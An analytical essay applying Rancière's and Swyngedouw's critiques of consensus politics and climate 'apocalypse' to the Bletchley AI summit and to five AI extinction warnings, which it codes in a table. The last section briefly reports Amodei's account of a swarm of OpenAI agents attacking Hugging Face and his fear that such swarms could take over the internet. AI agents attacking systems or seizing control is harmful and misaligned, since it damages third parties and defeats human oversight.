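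Amba Kak, the executive director of the AI Now Institute, which studies the power of technology companies, spoke to ministers and company executives on the second day. Kak (2023), in *Remarks from AI Now ED Amba Kak*, told them that they risked "further entrenching the dominance of a handful of private actors" over the economy and social institutions. She objected to the assumption that AI must keep growing in scale, since larger models need chips, cloud computing and data that only a few firms control. She said she was one of "woefully few" civil society voices present, and that people who represent the public should lead the discussion because the companies had a direct interest in its outcome.

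Sunak had just announced an agreement under which companies would let governments test new models before release. Kak welcomed independent testing, but asked why a company would change a product against its own business goals when the arrangement was voluntary. She wanted enforceable consequences for any harms the tests revealed.

### Whether they disputed the answer or the right to speak

The open letter contains complaints about both topics and participants. Ministers could have dealt with some of the complaints about topics by adding an afternoon on algorithmic dismissal, but with the same guest list the unions would still have been excluded. Ministers could also have invited ten union leaders to discuss only catastrophic risk. The letter gives reason to object to either concession, so the right to speak was a real part of the dispute.

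Even so, a request for a seat falls short of dissensus in Rancière's sense. Dillon stresses that the uncounted do not ask those in power for a recount, because they dispute the authority of whoever does the counting. The signatories did ask the prime minister for a recount, arguing partly that they would bring a wider range of expertise. Many of them also spoke for other people, whereas Corcoran describes politics as the moment when the excluded "stand up and speak for themselves". That description fits a union better than a human rights organisation, and the plebeians better than either.

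Kak's remarks come closer, even though she was an invited guest. In *Disagreement*, Rancière defines disagreement as a conflict between people who use the same word and understand different things by it. Everyone at Bletchley wanted AI to be safe, and Kak asked "safety for whom?" She also cited the American vice-president, Kamala Harris, who had said that an old person who loses health cover, or someone wrongly imprisoned because of facial recognition, faces an existential risk. By applying the summit's most serious term to these cases, Kak disputed what the summit was about. She then asked for the next meeting to be "designed to contest, rather than reinforce, concentration of power".

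Her presence is also the best evidence against Rancière's reading. Her institute and Mozilla had also signed the open letter, and both her institute and the Mozilla Foundation were on the guest list. In its summary, the UK government reports a range of views about which risks should come first, and a substantive discussion of threats to democracy, human rights and equality. Several participants wanted to turn the companies' voluntary commitments into law.

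Academics writing in The Conversation had feared that a summit on "safety" would reduce regulation to technical problems for experts in industry and government. They concluded afterwards that their worries were "somewhat misplaced", because the Declaration covered nearly every issue that AI raises. They still called for wide democratic participation in deciding how to rank the values it lists.

The unions were also never in the plebeians' position, since ministers knew who the TUC was and nobody treated its letter as noise. Any meeting of 150 people leaves out nearly everybody, and the people left out can still write, strike, lobby and vote.

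But people can be present and heard without being a party to the decision. The UK government reports that civil society representatives attended on the second day, and that "countries and companies" agreed on the plan for testing. It also records a call for everyone to act quickly, "in particular governments and frontier AI developers". In the discussion of equity, the public appears as people who should benefit from AI and be protected from its harms. This matches the first step in Corcoran's account of consensus fairly closely, since it treats the people as a population with needs.

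This division can be defended on practical grounds, since only a company can hand over its model and only a few specialists know how to test it for dangerous abilities. That is a good reason to include those specialists, but their expertise does not settle how much risk is acceptable or what should happen to a company whose model fails. A bus driver is as entitled as a chief executive to argue about both questions. Kak's demand for enforceable consequences concerned the second, which the voluntary agreement had left largely to the companies' goodwill.

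The talk of catastrophe is harder to blame for this, because governments that want to regulate or attract an industry tend to invite its executives whatever the topic. Abby Burke of the Open Rights Group did blame it, saying that the focus on "future, apocalyptic risks" obscured what British public bodies were already doing with automated decisions. Isolating the effect of the framing would require comparing Bletchley with a similar summit on, say, AI and economic growth, to see whether the unions did better there.

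### Whether the theory makes politics too rare

Almost nothing anyone did around Bletchley was politics by Rancière's strict standard. The open letter asked for inclusion, Kak spoke by invitation, and the lobbying before and after was a way of managing interests. Dillon accepts that politics in this sense may happen only rarely, and Corcoran calls it "often short-lived". This makes the theory awkward to use against AI summits, because showing that one summit failed the test reveals little if nearly every meeting fails it.

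Several scholars have raised the general objection. *Jacques Rancière*, a chapter published by Oxford University Press, explains that Rancière's political actors behave as if they already had the part that the order denies them. It adds that his focus on moments of disruption exposes him to the charge of reducing democratic politics to "immediate acts of negation". Olsen (2021), in *Rancière's Two Theses on Politics*, calls Rancière's dualism "disempowering". An organiser who has spent ten years getting an employer to disclose how its hiring software works would have reason to agree, because hearing that all her work belonged to the police order teaches her nothing about what to do next.

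One reply comes from the political theorist Samuel Chambers. According to Syndicate's *Symposium Introduction* to his book on Rancière, he argues that politics and police always blend without merging into one, so nobody should look for a pure politics. On this view, the open letter could be both a request for seats and, in part, a challenge to the summit's idea of safety. A second reply is that Rancière never says everything other than politics is worthless, since he thinks some police orders are better than others. A summit with unions at the table would be a better one, even if inviting them were not itself a political event. A third reply is that disruption takes organisation, as it did for the thousands of plebeians who gathered on the same hill.

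These replies defend organising against dismissal, but they also weaken the theory. If every event is a mixture, the theory needs a way to judge how political a given event was, and Rancière doesn't provide one. His own example suggests a test. The plebeians succeeded because the senators, who had denied that there was anyone to answer, had to answer them. According to Livy, the plebeians also won tribunes, their own officials with the power to protect them, so the interruption led to an institution. One could ask of any action over AI whether someone who could previously ignore a group now has to give it reasons.

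By that measure the open letter achieved little at the summit, and Kak perhaps a little more. But a union can meet that standard through ordinary bargaining, for instance by winning an agreement that obliges an employer to justify each dismissal its software recommends. Though Rancière would strictly class these negotiations as police, not politics, a worker who can now demand a reason has gained much of what the plebeians wanted, without having to leave the city as they did.

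## Swyngedouw's argument about climate apocalypse, and its critics

Erik Swyngedouw applied ideas from Mouffe, Rancière and Žižek to climate change. When he published *Apocalypse Forever?* in 2010, worrying about the climate had become respectable. Hammond reports that news coverage of climate change grew two and a half times in the United States and four times in Britain between 2003 and 2006, and that by 2006 hardly any of it still gave sceptics equal weight. Most politicians, business leaders, campaigners and scientists seemed to agree that disaster threatened. Swyngedouw wanted to explain why such broad agreement did so little to change the economy that produced the emissions.

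### From catastrophe to management

Swyngedouw's argument begins with images of catastrophe. *The Non-political Politics of Climate Change*, which restates the argument three years later, quotes Prince Charles, who warned a state dinner in Chile of severe consequences "for every person on this earth", and the scientist James Lovelock, who thought that survival might require "the suspension of democratic government" during the emergency. Few people go as far as Lovelock, but Swyngedouw also objects to Prince Charles's milder statement, because a disaster that befalls every person seems to have no culprits and no beneficiaries.

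Swyngedouw next argues that scientific agreement slides into political agreement, and governments adopt a particular remedy as if it followed from the measurements. He thinks people with different ideas of a good society should have argued about the remedy first. Hammond gives the example of the British law of June 2019 that commits the country to net zero emissions by 2050. An unelected committee proposed the target, no party had put it to the voters, and it became law within weeks, although the Chancellor at the time expected it to cost more than £1 trillion.

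People then focus their fear on a single object, carbon dioxide (CO2), a gas with no owners or interests, which they also hope to control. In a 2025 lecture reported by the European Center for Populism Studies, or ECPS (2025), Swyngedouw complained that every tonne of CO2 counts as identical, whoever emits it and for whatever purpose. He added that the top tenth of emitters cause nearly half of all energy-related emissions and the poorest tenth cause 0.2 per cent. Those figures weaken his complaint a little, since calculating them requires treating every tonne alike.

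Once people can measure CO2, they can also trade it. In a carbon market, a government limits total emissions, issues permits up to that limit and lets companies buy and sell them. Swyngedouw notes that trade in CO2 futures and options on the European climate exchange grew from nothing in 2005 to more than three billion tonnes by June 2010, while prices fluctuated between under 10 and over 30 euros a tonne. He regards carbon trading as a remedy from within the system, because it prescribes more buying and selling for a problem he blames on the endless expansion of buying and selling. Many schemes also let companies pay for reductions elsewhere instead of cutting their own emissions. *El apocalipsis es decepcionante* ("The Apocalypse Is Disappointing"; Swyngedouw, 2021) quotes the climate scientist Kevin Anderson, who compared this to paying a poor person to diet for us.

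Finally, experts and recognised stakeholders take over. Under the Kyoto Protocol, the 1997 emissions treaty, they calculate risks, assess themselves and check one another's accounts. Their disagreements stay within what Rancière calls consensus.

Swyngedouw's steps don't follow from one another as closely as he suggests. Economists who want to put a price on carbon usually argue that polluters should pay for the damage they do to others, and they would say the same about a factory that only dirtied its neighbours' washing. Governments that already favoured markets had reasons to choose a market remedy whether or not anyone spoke of the end of civilisation. Fear may have made a remedy seem more urgent, but Swyngedouw doesn't show that it led governments to choose a market one.

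### Eight marks of climate populism

Most writers use "populism" for a politics that sets a virtuous people against a corrupt elite. Swyngedouw means a politics that unites the people against an external enemy and asks the elites to act, without disputing the order itself. He finds eight marks of it in the mainstream language of climate change:

1. Speakers present climate change as a threat to all humanity, so that everyone appears as a potential victim and the differences between people drop out.
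2. They set nature apart from society and credit it with the power to destroy civilisations, even though they admit that people caused the warming.
3. They make the enemy an outside thing, CO2, that has intruded into an otherwise sound system.
4. They speak in the name of the people but rely on scientific experts whom they take to be neutral.
5. They appeal to a common predicament and to cooperation, and identify no group, such as workers or women, whose struggle would bring about the change.
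6. They address their demands to the elites, whom they want to act and do not try to replace.
7. They give the future they want no proper political name, such as socialism or liberalism, and use vague words such as "sustainability".
8. They make particular demands, such as cutting CO2, that never grow into a positive project for a different society.

Swyngedouw's list grew from ten marks in 2021 to eleven in *(Il)liberal Climate Populism* (2022). The most useful addition is the claim that climate policy moves problems around instead of solving them, as when a government replaces coal with nuclear power and acquires nuclear waste. By the 2025 lecture he had twelve theses, and he invited the audience to replace "CO2" with "migrant" and see how much of the language still worked. He was comparing the form of the two arguments, not claiming that climate campaigners share the aims of the nationalist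 right.

Hammond and Ortega Breton, in *Eco-Apocalypse*, describe a film that closely fits the sixth mark. The Danish foreign ministry made it for the opening of the 2009 climate summit in Copenhagen. A girl has a nightmare about floods and tornadoes, and her father calms her by showing her the summit's website. She then climbs to the roof and films herself saying "please help the world". In the same year the British government ran a campaign that urged citizens to put pressure on it by pledging their support for a global deal, because ministers needed public backing to negotiate.

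However, the marks are less damning than they look, because most of them also fit the campaign that eradicated smallpox. The virus was an outside enemy that threatened everyone, neutral experts directed the work, and nobody had to name a political future to vaccinate a village. The marks describe a form of argument, and that form misleads people only if it hides social causes of the danger. This is plausible for climate change, since the economy runs largely on fossil fuels, but Swyngedouw has to argue for it separately from the list.

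Swyngedouw does not object to decisive action itself. In 2013 he mentioned the extraordinary good that eradicating HIV would do, and argued that every real intervention shuts out some alternatives and some people. He wants those who intervene to defend their choice politically, instead of claiming that nature or the right climate requires it.

### Why the apocalypse lasts forever

The "forever" in the title refers to an end that never comes. In the 2025 lecture, Swyngedouw remarked that people have said for decades that it is five minutes to midnight, and that it never gets any later. Older stories about the end promised something after it. Christians expected a judgement and then a new world, and many Marxists expected the collapse of capitalism to make room for socialism. In the climate version, the best possible outcome is that the disaster does not happen and life goes on. Swyngedouw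 calls this a pure negativity "without promises of redemption" ("sin promesas de redención" in the Spanish text).

This matters for his argument because people who only want to put off the end, and don't imagine different futures, have little to argue about except the method. A danger that stays close without arriving has to be managed indefinitely, and he adds, following the French philosopher Alain Badiou, that managing fear has become a central theme of capitalist culture.

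Hammond and Ortega Breton think popular culture does offer a kind of redemption, though a small and private one. In the film *The Day After Tomorrow* (2004), a climate scientist fails to convince the authorities, the northern hemisphere freezes, and he sets out to rescue his estranged son. Nature transforms society while people mend their relationships. They call this "pseudo redemption". It gives Swyngedouw some support, since the audience gets a satisfying ending without any political change that people chose.

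A campaigner who says "ten years left" in 1990 and again in 2020 may have simplified a gradual process without trying to manage anyone's fear. Harm from warming builds up over time, so there is no single date after which effort becomes pointless. Swyngedouw's complaint about the missing future still holds, because someone can describe a gradual danger accurately and have no idea what sort of society should follow it.

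### Knowing and acting as if one did not

In his later papers, Swyngedouw turned to psychoanalysis to explain the long failure of climate policy. Global carbon emissions rose by 65 per cent between 1990 and 2018, while governments were building their climate institutions. He drew especially on the idea of fetishistic disavowal, which the French psychoanalyst Octave Mannoni summed up in 1969 as "I know well, but all the same". Unlike people who deny climate change, those who disavow it openly accept the facts but live as if they weren't true.

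Swyngedouw uses the word "fetishistic" by analogy with sexual fetishism, in which desire fixes on a shoe so that the person need not face the whole, more difficult relationship. Many people want a just and stable world, but getting it would mean confronting class power and giving up much of the life they are used to. So their desire fixes on a smaller goal, reducing CO2. They can then take climate change seriously and look for solutions in technology and better institutions without changing the distribution of power.

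Swyngedouw also applies this to activists, and describes two types. The "hysteric" keeps demanding that those in charge do the right thing. The "obsessive" recycles, gives up meat and feels that everything would collapse if he stopped. Swyngedouw thinks both preserve the belief that somebody is in charge. In 2022 he wrote that even radical groups such as Extinction Rebellion, which want the elites to listen to scientists, attract media interest but mostly fail to steer policy towards real change. He insists that he is not arguing against climate activism, which he thinks people should support by every possible means.

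People can know about climate change and still fly for simpler reasons than repressed trauma. One passenger's decision makes no measurable difference, and one country's cuts mostly benefit other countries, so each has a reason to wait for the rest. Economists have long explained overfishing the same way. This explains less well why people take such satisfaction in small gestures they know are useless, and Swyngedouw may have noticed something real there.

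The theory of disavowal also makes Swyngedouw's position harder to test. If an activist who recycles is obsessive, one who protests is hysterical, and one who gives up is melancholic or cynical, then nothing an activist does can show the diagnosis is wrong.

In later work, Swyngedouw also argues that the apocalypse has already happened for many people, such as those who have lost their land or water and those who have fled. He calls it "combined and uneven", after Trotsky's phrase about capitalist development. He has compared the world to the *Titanic*, where many first-class passengers found a lifeboat. On this view, the warning that it is nearly too late expresses the fear of people who are still safe.

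Swyngedouw therefore concludes that "humanity" cannot be saved, because it does not yet exist. He takes this from the French writer Maurice Blanchot, who wrote about the nuclear threat in the 1960s. The wars and inequalities among human beings show that they do not form a community, and a warning on behalf of humanity hides this. Swyngedouw quotes the philosopher Alenka Zupančič, who reads Blanchot as saying that the world is still worth saving, and worth more than ever now that people have at least an abstract idea of it as a whole. The task is to create a humanity, which Blanchot called communism.

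These later papers change the thesis more than Swyngedouw acknowledges. He still says that people must reject the apocalyptic promise outright, yet he also describes an apocalypse and hopes that recognising it will start a new politics. His apocalypse differs because it is happening now, to particular people, who can be asked who did this to them. If so, the problem is with describing catastrophe as always in the future and always universal, not with catastrophic language as such.

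### The critics at Copenhagen and before

The geographer James McCarthy stated his objection in the title of a 2013 article, *We Have Never Been "Post-Political"*. He looks back to the Progressive Era, the decades around 1900, when American reformers tried to take the management of natural resources out of politics and give it to experts. He calls the attempt "an utter failure". Business interests gained influence in the new agencies and eventually captured some of them. Scientists brought their own politics into their work. The people who lived under the new rules resisted and altered them, so practice often had little in common with official policy.

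If McCarthy is right, "post-political" describes a condition that administrators want but seldom achieve. This resembles Rancière's view that the state must keep depoliticising because disputes keep reopening. Swyngedouw could reply that an agency captured by industry hardly shows that anyone disturbed the economic order. But McCarthy's point about local resistance is harder for him to answer, because the people who resisted had no recognised stake and still changed the outcome.

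Critics have a more recent case in the protests at the Copenhagen summit. Chatterton, Featherstone and Routledge, in *Articulating Climate Justice in Copenhagen*, argue that the protesters framed climate politics as an antagonism and so broke with the attempt to make it post-political. They also found that people ran parts of the protest as a shared resource and formed alliances between struggles in different countries. Featherstone (2013), in *The Contested Politics of Climate Change and the Crisis of Neo-liberalism*, describes a small demonstration outside the conference centre, where speakers from groups in the Philippines, Senegal, India and Brazil demanded reparations and linked climate change to colonial history. He adds that police repression of the protests opened up debate about climate politics.

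According to *The people's climate summit in Cochabamba*, more than 50,000 people attended the counter-summit over two weeks, and the slogans in the streets ranged from polite requests for action to "shut down capitalism, now!" The Venezuelan president, Hugo Chávez, quoted one of the slogans in his speech to the official conference.

This is good evidence that some people disputed the economic order because of climate change, but weaker evidence about climate politics as a whole. The authors took part in the mobilisations themselves, as Routledge acknowledges in *Climate Justice*, and they chose to write about the most radical part of the movement. It is also awkward to use these activists against Swyngedouw, because many of them agreed with him. Climate Justice Action set out to break the consensus at Copenhagen, so it evidently saw one there. Hammond reports that its members told people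 to forget shorter showers, presumably because others were promoting that kind of individual action.

In *Searching for "the Political" in Environmental Politics* (2014), the Belgian scholars Anneleen Kenis and Matthias Lievens offer a way to reconcile the two sides. They treat depoliticisation largely as a matter of representation. Conflict over the environment is constant, but some descriptions of the issue hide it and others can make it visible again. On this reading, the Copenhagen protests don't refute Swyngedouw, because his claim concerns the dominant description and the protesters supplied a rival one. But the protests do undermine his larger suggestion that a whole society has become post-political. Hammond, however, thinks representation is only a symptom of a deeper problem, a loss of confidence that people can change society at all.

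Hammond and Ortega Breton take this further and raise an objection opposite to McCarthy's. They doubt that there was much conflict left for fear of catastrophe to suppress after the cold war, when the old contest between left and right had collapsed. Swyngedouw and Žižek sometimes write as though such a conflict would otherwise break out. In Hammond and Ortega Breton's account, politicians took up the climate because they lacked a purpose and wanted one. These politicians had trouble interesting the public in it, so the British government ended up campaigning for pressure on itself. If this is correct, ending the talk of catastrophe would not release a suppressed struggle over ownership.

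Hammond quotes a passage that fits both accounts, from a 1991 report by the Club of Rome, an association of business people, officials and scientists. According to the report, global warming, water shortages and famine could serve as a "common enemy against whom we can unite" now that the cold war had ended. This very clearly expresses Swyngedouw's first and third marks. But the report also describes a public that had already become indifferent to governments and parties.

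### Movements after the apocalypse

The sociologists Carl Cassegård and Håkan Thörn argue in *Toward a Postapocalyptic Environmentalism?* (2018) that part of the environmental movement has stopped warning about the future and starts instead from losses that have already happened or that nobody can now prevent. One of the paper's examples is the tribunals for the rights of nature, where people from damaged places present cases about oil spills, dams and murdered opponents of mines. Another is the Dark Mountain Project, a group of British writers who gave up on saving the planet and found some hope in admitting it.

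The tribunals have victims, accused companies and a demand for justice, so the activists there have found the adversaries that Swyngedouw says mainstream campaigns lack. The Dark Mountain writers, by contrast, mostly share their grief with one another. Describing the apocalypse as already happening can therefore either start a political fight or end one.

It is also unclear how far this change has gone. Joost de Moor studied climate activists in five European cities and found that many thought it too late to avoid serious catastrophe, but that this belief had little effect on their groups, which still mostly campaigned for prevention. Some activists therefore seem to keep telling the older story, of a disaster that people can still avert, after they have privately stopped believing it. That looks like Mannoni's formula, although activists might also keep campaigning because preventing any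 warming still spares somebody.

Extinction Rebellion, which began in Britain in 2018, fits Swyngedouw's argument in its language of emergency and in the heading of one of its demands, "beyond politics". But that demand was for a citizens' assembly, a body of ordinary people chosen by lot, whose decisions the government should follow. Rancière regards the drawing of lots as the essence of democracy because it gives power to people with no special claim to it. By that standard, "beyond politics" meant beyond parliament and the parties, and the movement was asking for more politics than Britain had. Whether such an assembly would answer Swyngedouw's criticism depends largely on whether it can set its own question. Its members would enter the dispute he cares about if they could ask who should own the power stations, but if they could ask only how to reach net zero, they would just be joining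 the experts' discussion for a short time.

*Narrative Media Framing in Political Discourse* (2025) catalogues common stories about climate change. Its entry for "The collapse is imminent" comes close to Extinction Rebellion's outlook. The heroes are environmental activists and the villains are governments and politicians. In this story, politicians have broken the social contract by neglecting the crisis, and citizens must use civil disobedience to shock society into urgent action. Swyngedouw's third mark is missing because this apocalypse has human opponents. The sixth is present because the protesters want the same politicians to act, and they accuse them of delay without mentioning property. The catalogue does not show how common the story is, but it does show that a story can have some of the eight marks without the others, so one or two marks are not enough to infer the rest.

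### Where the consensus broke

Swyngedouw's claim that there is a consensus on climate fits the United States worst. The House of Representatives passed a bill for a national carbon market in 2009, but the Senate never voted on it. In 2022 Congress passed the largest climate law in US history with no Republican votes. Donald Trump has taken the country out of the Paris climate agreement twice. The consensus was much stronger in Britain, but in 2025 the Conservative leader turned against the 2050 target that her party had made law.

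Social media show a similar pattern. *Growing polarisation around climate change on social media* (2021) measures how far users divided into two camps in online discussion of the yearly United Nations climate conferences. Polarisation was low before the 2019 conference and much higher at the 2021 one, and the rise probably started around the global school and climate strikes of 2019. Emergency language spread at the same time. Hammond notes that the British parliament declared a climate emergency in May 2019, and that by August more than 900 jurisdictions in 18 countries had done so, according to one estimate. If apocalyptic language reduced conflict, polarisation should have fallen as that language spread. But this is only one period, and other things happened in it, including a pandemic. *Incivility in Public Health Policy Discussions Spills Over to Public Engagement* (2025) presents evidence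 that some of the hostility over COVID-19 carried over into arguments about the climate.

For the thesis, the content of the dispute between the camps matters more than its intensity. *Conflicting narratives and polarization on social media* (2025) compares left-leaning and right-leaning users between 2021 and 2023. The left spoke of a climate catastrophe and wanted speed limits and less coal. The right played down the role of CO2 and talked about the crimes of "climate terrorists". Some traces of a conspiracy story also appeared on the right, in which elites force ordinary people to eat insects while they themselves eat steaks on their yachts. This story sets the people against the rich, but in a form the left would reject. It fits Mouffe's view that denied conflict returns elsewhere. The 2021 study found that accusations of hypocrisy against politicians appealed to both sides.

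The companies with most to lose have also behaved as though the economic order were under threat. *Political Strategies to Overcome Climate Policy Obstructionism* (2023) describes an organised countermovement whose lobbying has done much to stall climate policy, and cites an estimate that the move away from fossil fuels puts $10 trillion of assets at risk. Such intense lobbying suggests that these companies see more at stake than the details of management.

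### What could count against the thesis

Swyngedouw had answered most of this in advance. In 2013 he wrote that people may disagree about technologies, organisation, timing and urgency, but not about the "socio-political framing of present and future natures". American Republicans and Democrats can fight for thirty years over whether to regulate emissions while both take the market economy for granted. Lobbyists defend an interest that everybody already recognises. Even people who want to shut down capitalism can protest in the street while delegates negotiate carbon prices indoors. On this view, such conflict does not count against his argument unless it affects the framing itself.

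The reply has some force, since most of the evidence above is about quarrels over emissions. But it does not support the claim that apocalyptic language protects the frame, because the party that rejects the apocalypse defends private ownership at least as firmly as the party that accepts it. If the frame is safe with or without the fear, something else is protecting it. Swyngedouw could answer that the left would have attacked the frame by now without the fear, and he may be right. To show this, he would need evidence about the left in places or periods where it cared about the climate but didn't speak of catastrophe.

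Swyngedouw's own account of the years after 2008 creates a further difficulty. He writes that when the financial crisis struck, elites put the climate aside and concentrated on restarting growth. If fear of climate catastrophe had done so much to support the existing order, it is odd that they dropped it when that order was in most danger.

The worst problem with this reply is that it can accommodate any counterexample. In 2020, for instance, Germany ordered its coal plants to close by 2038 and agreed to pay the operators more than four billion euros. One could say that the state overrode the owners' plans for their property because of the climate, or equally that it respected their property enough to compensate them. Swyngedouw gives no rule for deciding between these readings. If only the end of capitalism counts as disputing the frame, his thesis amounts to the claim that capitalism exists.

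The American plan for a Green New Deal is a fairer test. In 2019 its supporters in Congress proposed a ten-year national mobilisation against climate change that would also guarantee every American a job. They used the language of emergency, but their programme had a name, a positive picture of society and opponents who fought it. It therefore lacks the seventh and eighth marks and arguably the third, and it counts against the claim that fear of catastrophe stops people from proposing a different future. The plan didn't pass, and Swyngedouw might call it a plan for greener growth, but he could hardly say it lacked a political project.

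One could make the thesis testable by dropping its claim about society as a whole and defining in advance what counts as reaching the frame. A reasonable threshold would be a demand to limit what owners may do with their property, or to transfer a decision from them to somebody else, neither of which requires a revolution. A researcher could then collect apocalyptic and non-apocalyptic statements and campaigns on the same issue and compare how often each group made such demands and won them. If the apocalyptic ones did so as often as the others, Swyngedouw would be wrong about the effect of the fear, even if he were right that most people do not challenge the economic order.

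## Swyngedouw's tests applied to statements on AI and extinction

Swyngedouw's eight marks describe a way of talking, so anyone can check a text about AI for them. A text can have some of the marks without the others, so each mark needs to be checked separately. Five well-known warnings make a useful comparison because their writers ask for quite different things. They are a one-sentence statement by scientists and company heads (2023), a petition against superintelligence (2025), a book for general readers (2025), a letter from employees of the leading AI companies (2026) and an essay by the head of one of those companies (2026). These five are not a representative sample, and a study of how people usually talk about AI and extinction would need hundreds of texts.

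Neither Swyngedouw nor any of the writers has made this comparison. The judgements are original to this reference, and a careful reader could reach the opposite conclusion on several of them.

### What the five texts ask for

In May 2023 the Center for AI Safety, a San Francisco nonprofit, published a 22-word statement that reducing "the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority", alongside other large risks such as pandemics and nuclear war. The signatories included Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, two of the scientists who made modern AI possible, and the heads of two leading AI companies, Sam Altman of OpenAI and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind (Center for AI Safety, *AI Extinction Statement Press Release*, 2023). Dario Amodei, who runs Anthropic, also signed (*Statement on AI Extinction*).

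The signatories don't say who should reduce the risk, or how. DW's *Top AI executives warn of 'risk of extinction'* (2023) reports that the organisers wrote in a preamble that people find it difficult to voice concern about the most severe risks, and that they wanted to "open up discussion". Vincent's *Tech world warns risk of extinction from AI* quotes the Center's director, Dan Hendrycks, who told the Australian broadcaster ABC that the public "deserves to know what the stakes are". The organisers seem to have wanted to make the subject respectable.

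In October 2025 the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on the dangers of powerful technologies, asked for much more in its *Statement on Superintelligence*, which calls for "a prohibition on the development of superintelligence". The prohibition would last until most scientists agree that developers can build superintelligence safely and keep it under control, and until the plan also has "strong public buy-in". Above this demand, the organisers note that many leading AI companies aim to build superintelligence within a decade, and they list concerns ranging from economic obsolescence and lost civil liberties to national security and possible extinction. They don't say who should impose the prohibition, though presumably only governments could.

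The signatories have little else in common. Bloomberg's *Prince Harry, Geoffrey Hinton Call for AI Superintelligence Ban* (2025) also names Steve Bannon, Donald Trump's former chief strategist. The Center for AI Safety's *AI Safety Newsletter #65* lists five Nobel laureates and several religious leaders among the signatories, whom it calls the broadest group ever to sign an open letter about AI safety. More than 71,000 people have signed, 5,000 of them through a parallel petition by the campaign group Ekō.

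Eliezer Yudkowsky, founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a small research group, and Nate Soares, its president, published *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* in September 2025. They argue that nobody knows how to give a machine the goals its makers intend, and that a superintelligence built with "anything remotely like current techniques" would kill everyone on Earth. They want governments to agree on a worldwide halt, put the most powerful computer chips under international monitoring, and stop, by force if necessary, any country that continues in secret. They ask readers to write to their representatives, vote and protest lawfully.

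The employees' letter, *Pacing the Frontier*, appeared on 28 July 2026. The Next Web's *1,134 AI insiders just asked Washington for a way to slow AI* gives an early count of the signatories, who worked for OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta. The programmer Simon Willison later found 1,324. Nolan (2026) reports in *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta* that they included senior executives. Amodei and OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, both signed, according to Notebookcheck's *OpenAI and Anthropic staff ask Washington to slow AI down*.

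Their reason was that the leading companies think they may be close to automating AI research, which could speed up progress by an amount that is hard to predict. The Next Web reports that they asked the US government to support international work on the methods and rules that would let people "deliberately pace the frontier" when AI systems do the research. They wanted the means to slow down if necessary, but did not ask anyone to slow down yet. The blogger Zvi writes in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter* that both OpenAI and Anthropic endorsed the letter.

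Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, went further in September and argued that the slowing should begin. He gave two reasons. AI systems had begun to do much of the work of building their successors, and in July a swarm of OpenAI's agents, programs that act on their own, had attacked Hugging Face, a company whose website developers use to share models. He feared that within six to twelve months a similar swarm could take over the entire internet and cause hundreds of billions of dollars of damage. He proposed three steps:

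1. Every leading company gives independent evaluators the kind of access its employees have. Anthropic committed itself to this at once.
2. Companies in democratic countries agree on safety standards and on limits to unchecked progress, with government help where the law stands in the way.
3. Democratic governments try to coordinate with authoritarian ones.

Amodei adds that pacing "does not mean halting model training or technical progress". In a follow-up dated November, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) calls stopping or pausing AI "both infeasible and undesirable" and outlines legislation that would include testing, auditing and speed limits.

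### What counts as meeting a mark

Seven of Swyngedouw's marks need a test that works for AI. The remaining one, an outside enemy, needs its own comparison because it depends on whether a misaligned system has the same role as carbon dioxide in climate policy.

- *Everyone a victim.* The writers describe a danger to everybody and mention no group that would suffer more than others, or gain.
- *A danger apart from society.* Swyngedouw found this in the way people talk about nature. The equivalent here is to describe the danger as something AI brings about, without mentioning who builds it or why.
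- *Neutral experts.* The writers leave specialists to judge what is safe, or rely on the authority of specialists, and do not ask what interests these people have.
- *No group behind the change.* They appeal for cooperation and identify no part of society whose struggle would bring the change about.
- *Demands on the elites.* They ask people in power to act, and leave with them the decision whether to build.
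- *A future without a political name.* They say nothing about the society they want, or describe it in words that nearly any party could use.
- *No wider project.* Somebody could grant their demand in full and leave the rest of the social order as it was, and they propose nothing beyond it.

A text is coded "partly" if it satisfies half of a test or if its wording supports both answers. An organiser's introduction counts as part of a text because readers see the two together, but signatories' statements elsewhere do not count. For the letter, the book and the essay, the coding is based on the passages that describe the danger and make the demands.

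| Mark | Center for AI Safety's sentence | Statement on Superintelligence | *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* | *Pacing the Frontier* | *We Must Pace the Frontier* |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Everyone a victim | Met | Partly: "civil liberties" | Met: "Everyone" | Partly: "emerging risks" | Partly: "serious economic disruption" |
| A danger apart from society | Met: "extinction from AI" | Not met: "stated goal" | Partly: "Anyone" | Partly: "accelerate AI progress" | Not met: "commercial incentives" |
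| Neutral experts | Met | Partly: "public buy-in" | Partly: "An Alchemy, Not a Science" | Partly: "society at large" | Met: "third party evaluators" |
| No group behind the change | Met | Partly: "oppose a rush" | Met | Met | Met |
| Demands on the elites | Partly: "global priority" | Partly: "prohibition" | Partly: "Shut It Down" | Met | Met |
| A future without a political name | Met | Met | Met | Met: "dramatically better future" | Partly: "democracy and freedom" |
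| No wider project | Met | Met | Met | Met | Met |

The Center for AI Safety's sentence fits Swyngedouw's description best, meeting six marks and partly meeting another. The Statement on Superintelligence fits worst, meeting two. The other three meet four each, though not the same four. The totals are only a rough measure, since the marks overlap and Swyngedouw never said they matter equally.

### The danger and the people who make it

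The Center's sentence names no human agent, not even the builders of AI. The signatories write of extinction "from AI", much as one might write of deaths from flooding, although several of them run companies that build it. Their comparison with nuclear war suggests some human responsibility, since governments start wars, but they also compare AI with pandemics.

The book's title deliberately identifies the builder only as "anyone". Yudkowsky and Soares want to persuade readers that, as long as nobody knows how to control the result, a careful company is no safer than a careless one, and a democracy is no safer than a dictatorship. Another reader could say that the book fails this test altogether, because it describes in detail what engineers do and harshly criticises the companies.

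Of the five statements, Amodei's essay names a commercial cause most plainly. He writes that a "race to the bottom, spurred by commercial incentives", can make the risks more acute. Dave Karpf, who studies technology and politics and is one of Amodei's sharper critics, agrees entirely. In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, Karpf (2026) adds that a few companies racing for customers and investors are a recipe for the worst outcomes. In an earlier essay, quoted in Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026), Amodei warned that "Humanity is about to be handed almost unimaginable power". He doesn't identify who is handing over the power in that sentence, although he counts AI companies among the risks later in the essay.

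The organisers of the Statement on Superintelligence also mention the companies and their "stated goal". The victims they describe are harder to code, because they list harms that would fall unequally without saying on whom. They speak of "human economic obsolescence", but people who live on a wage would feel it much sooner than people who own shares in the machines. They also list the loss of civil liberties, which some people take from others.

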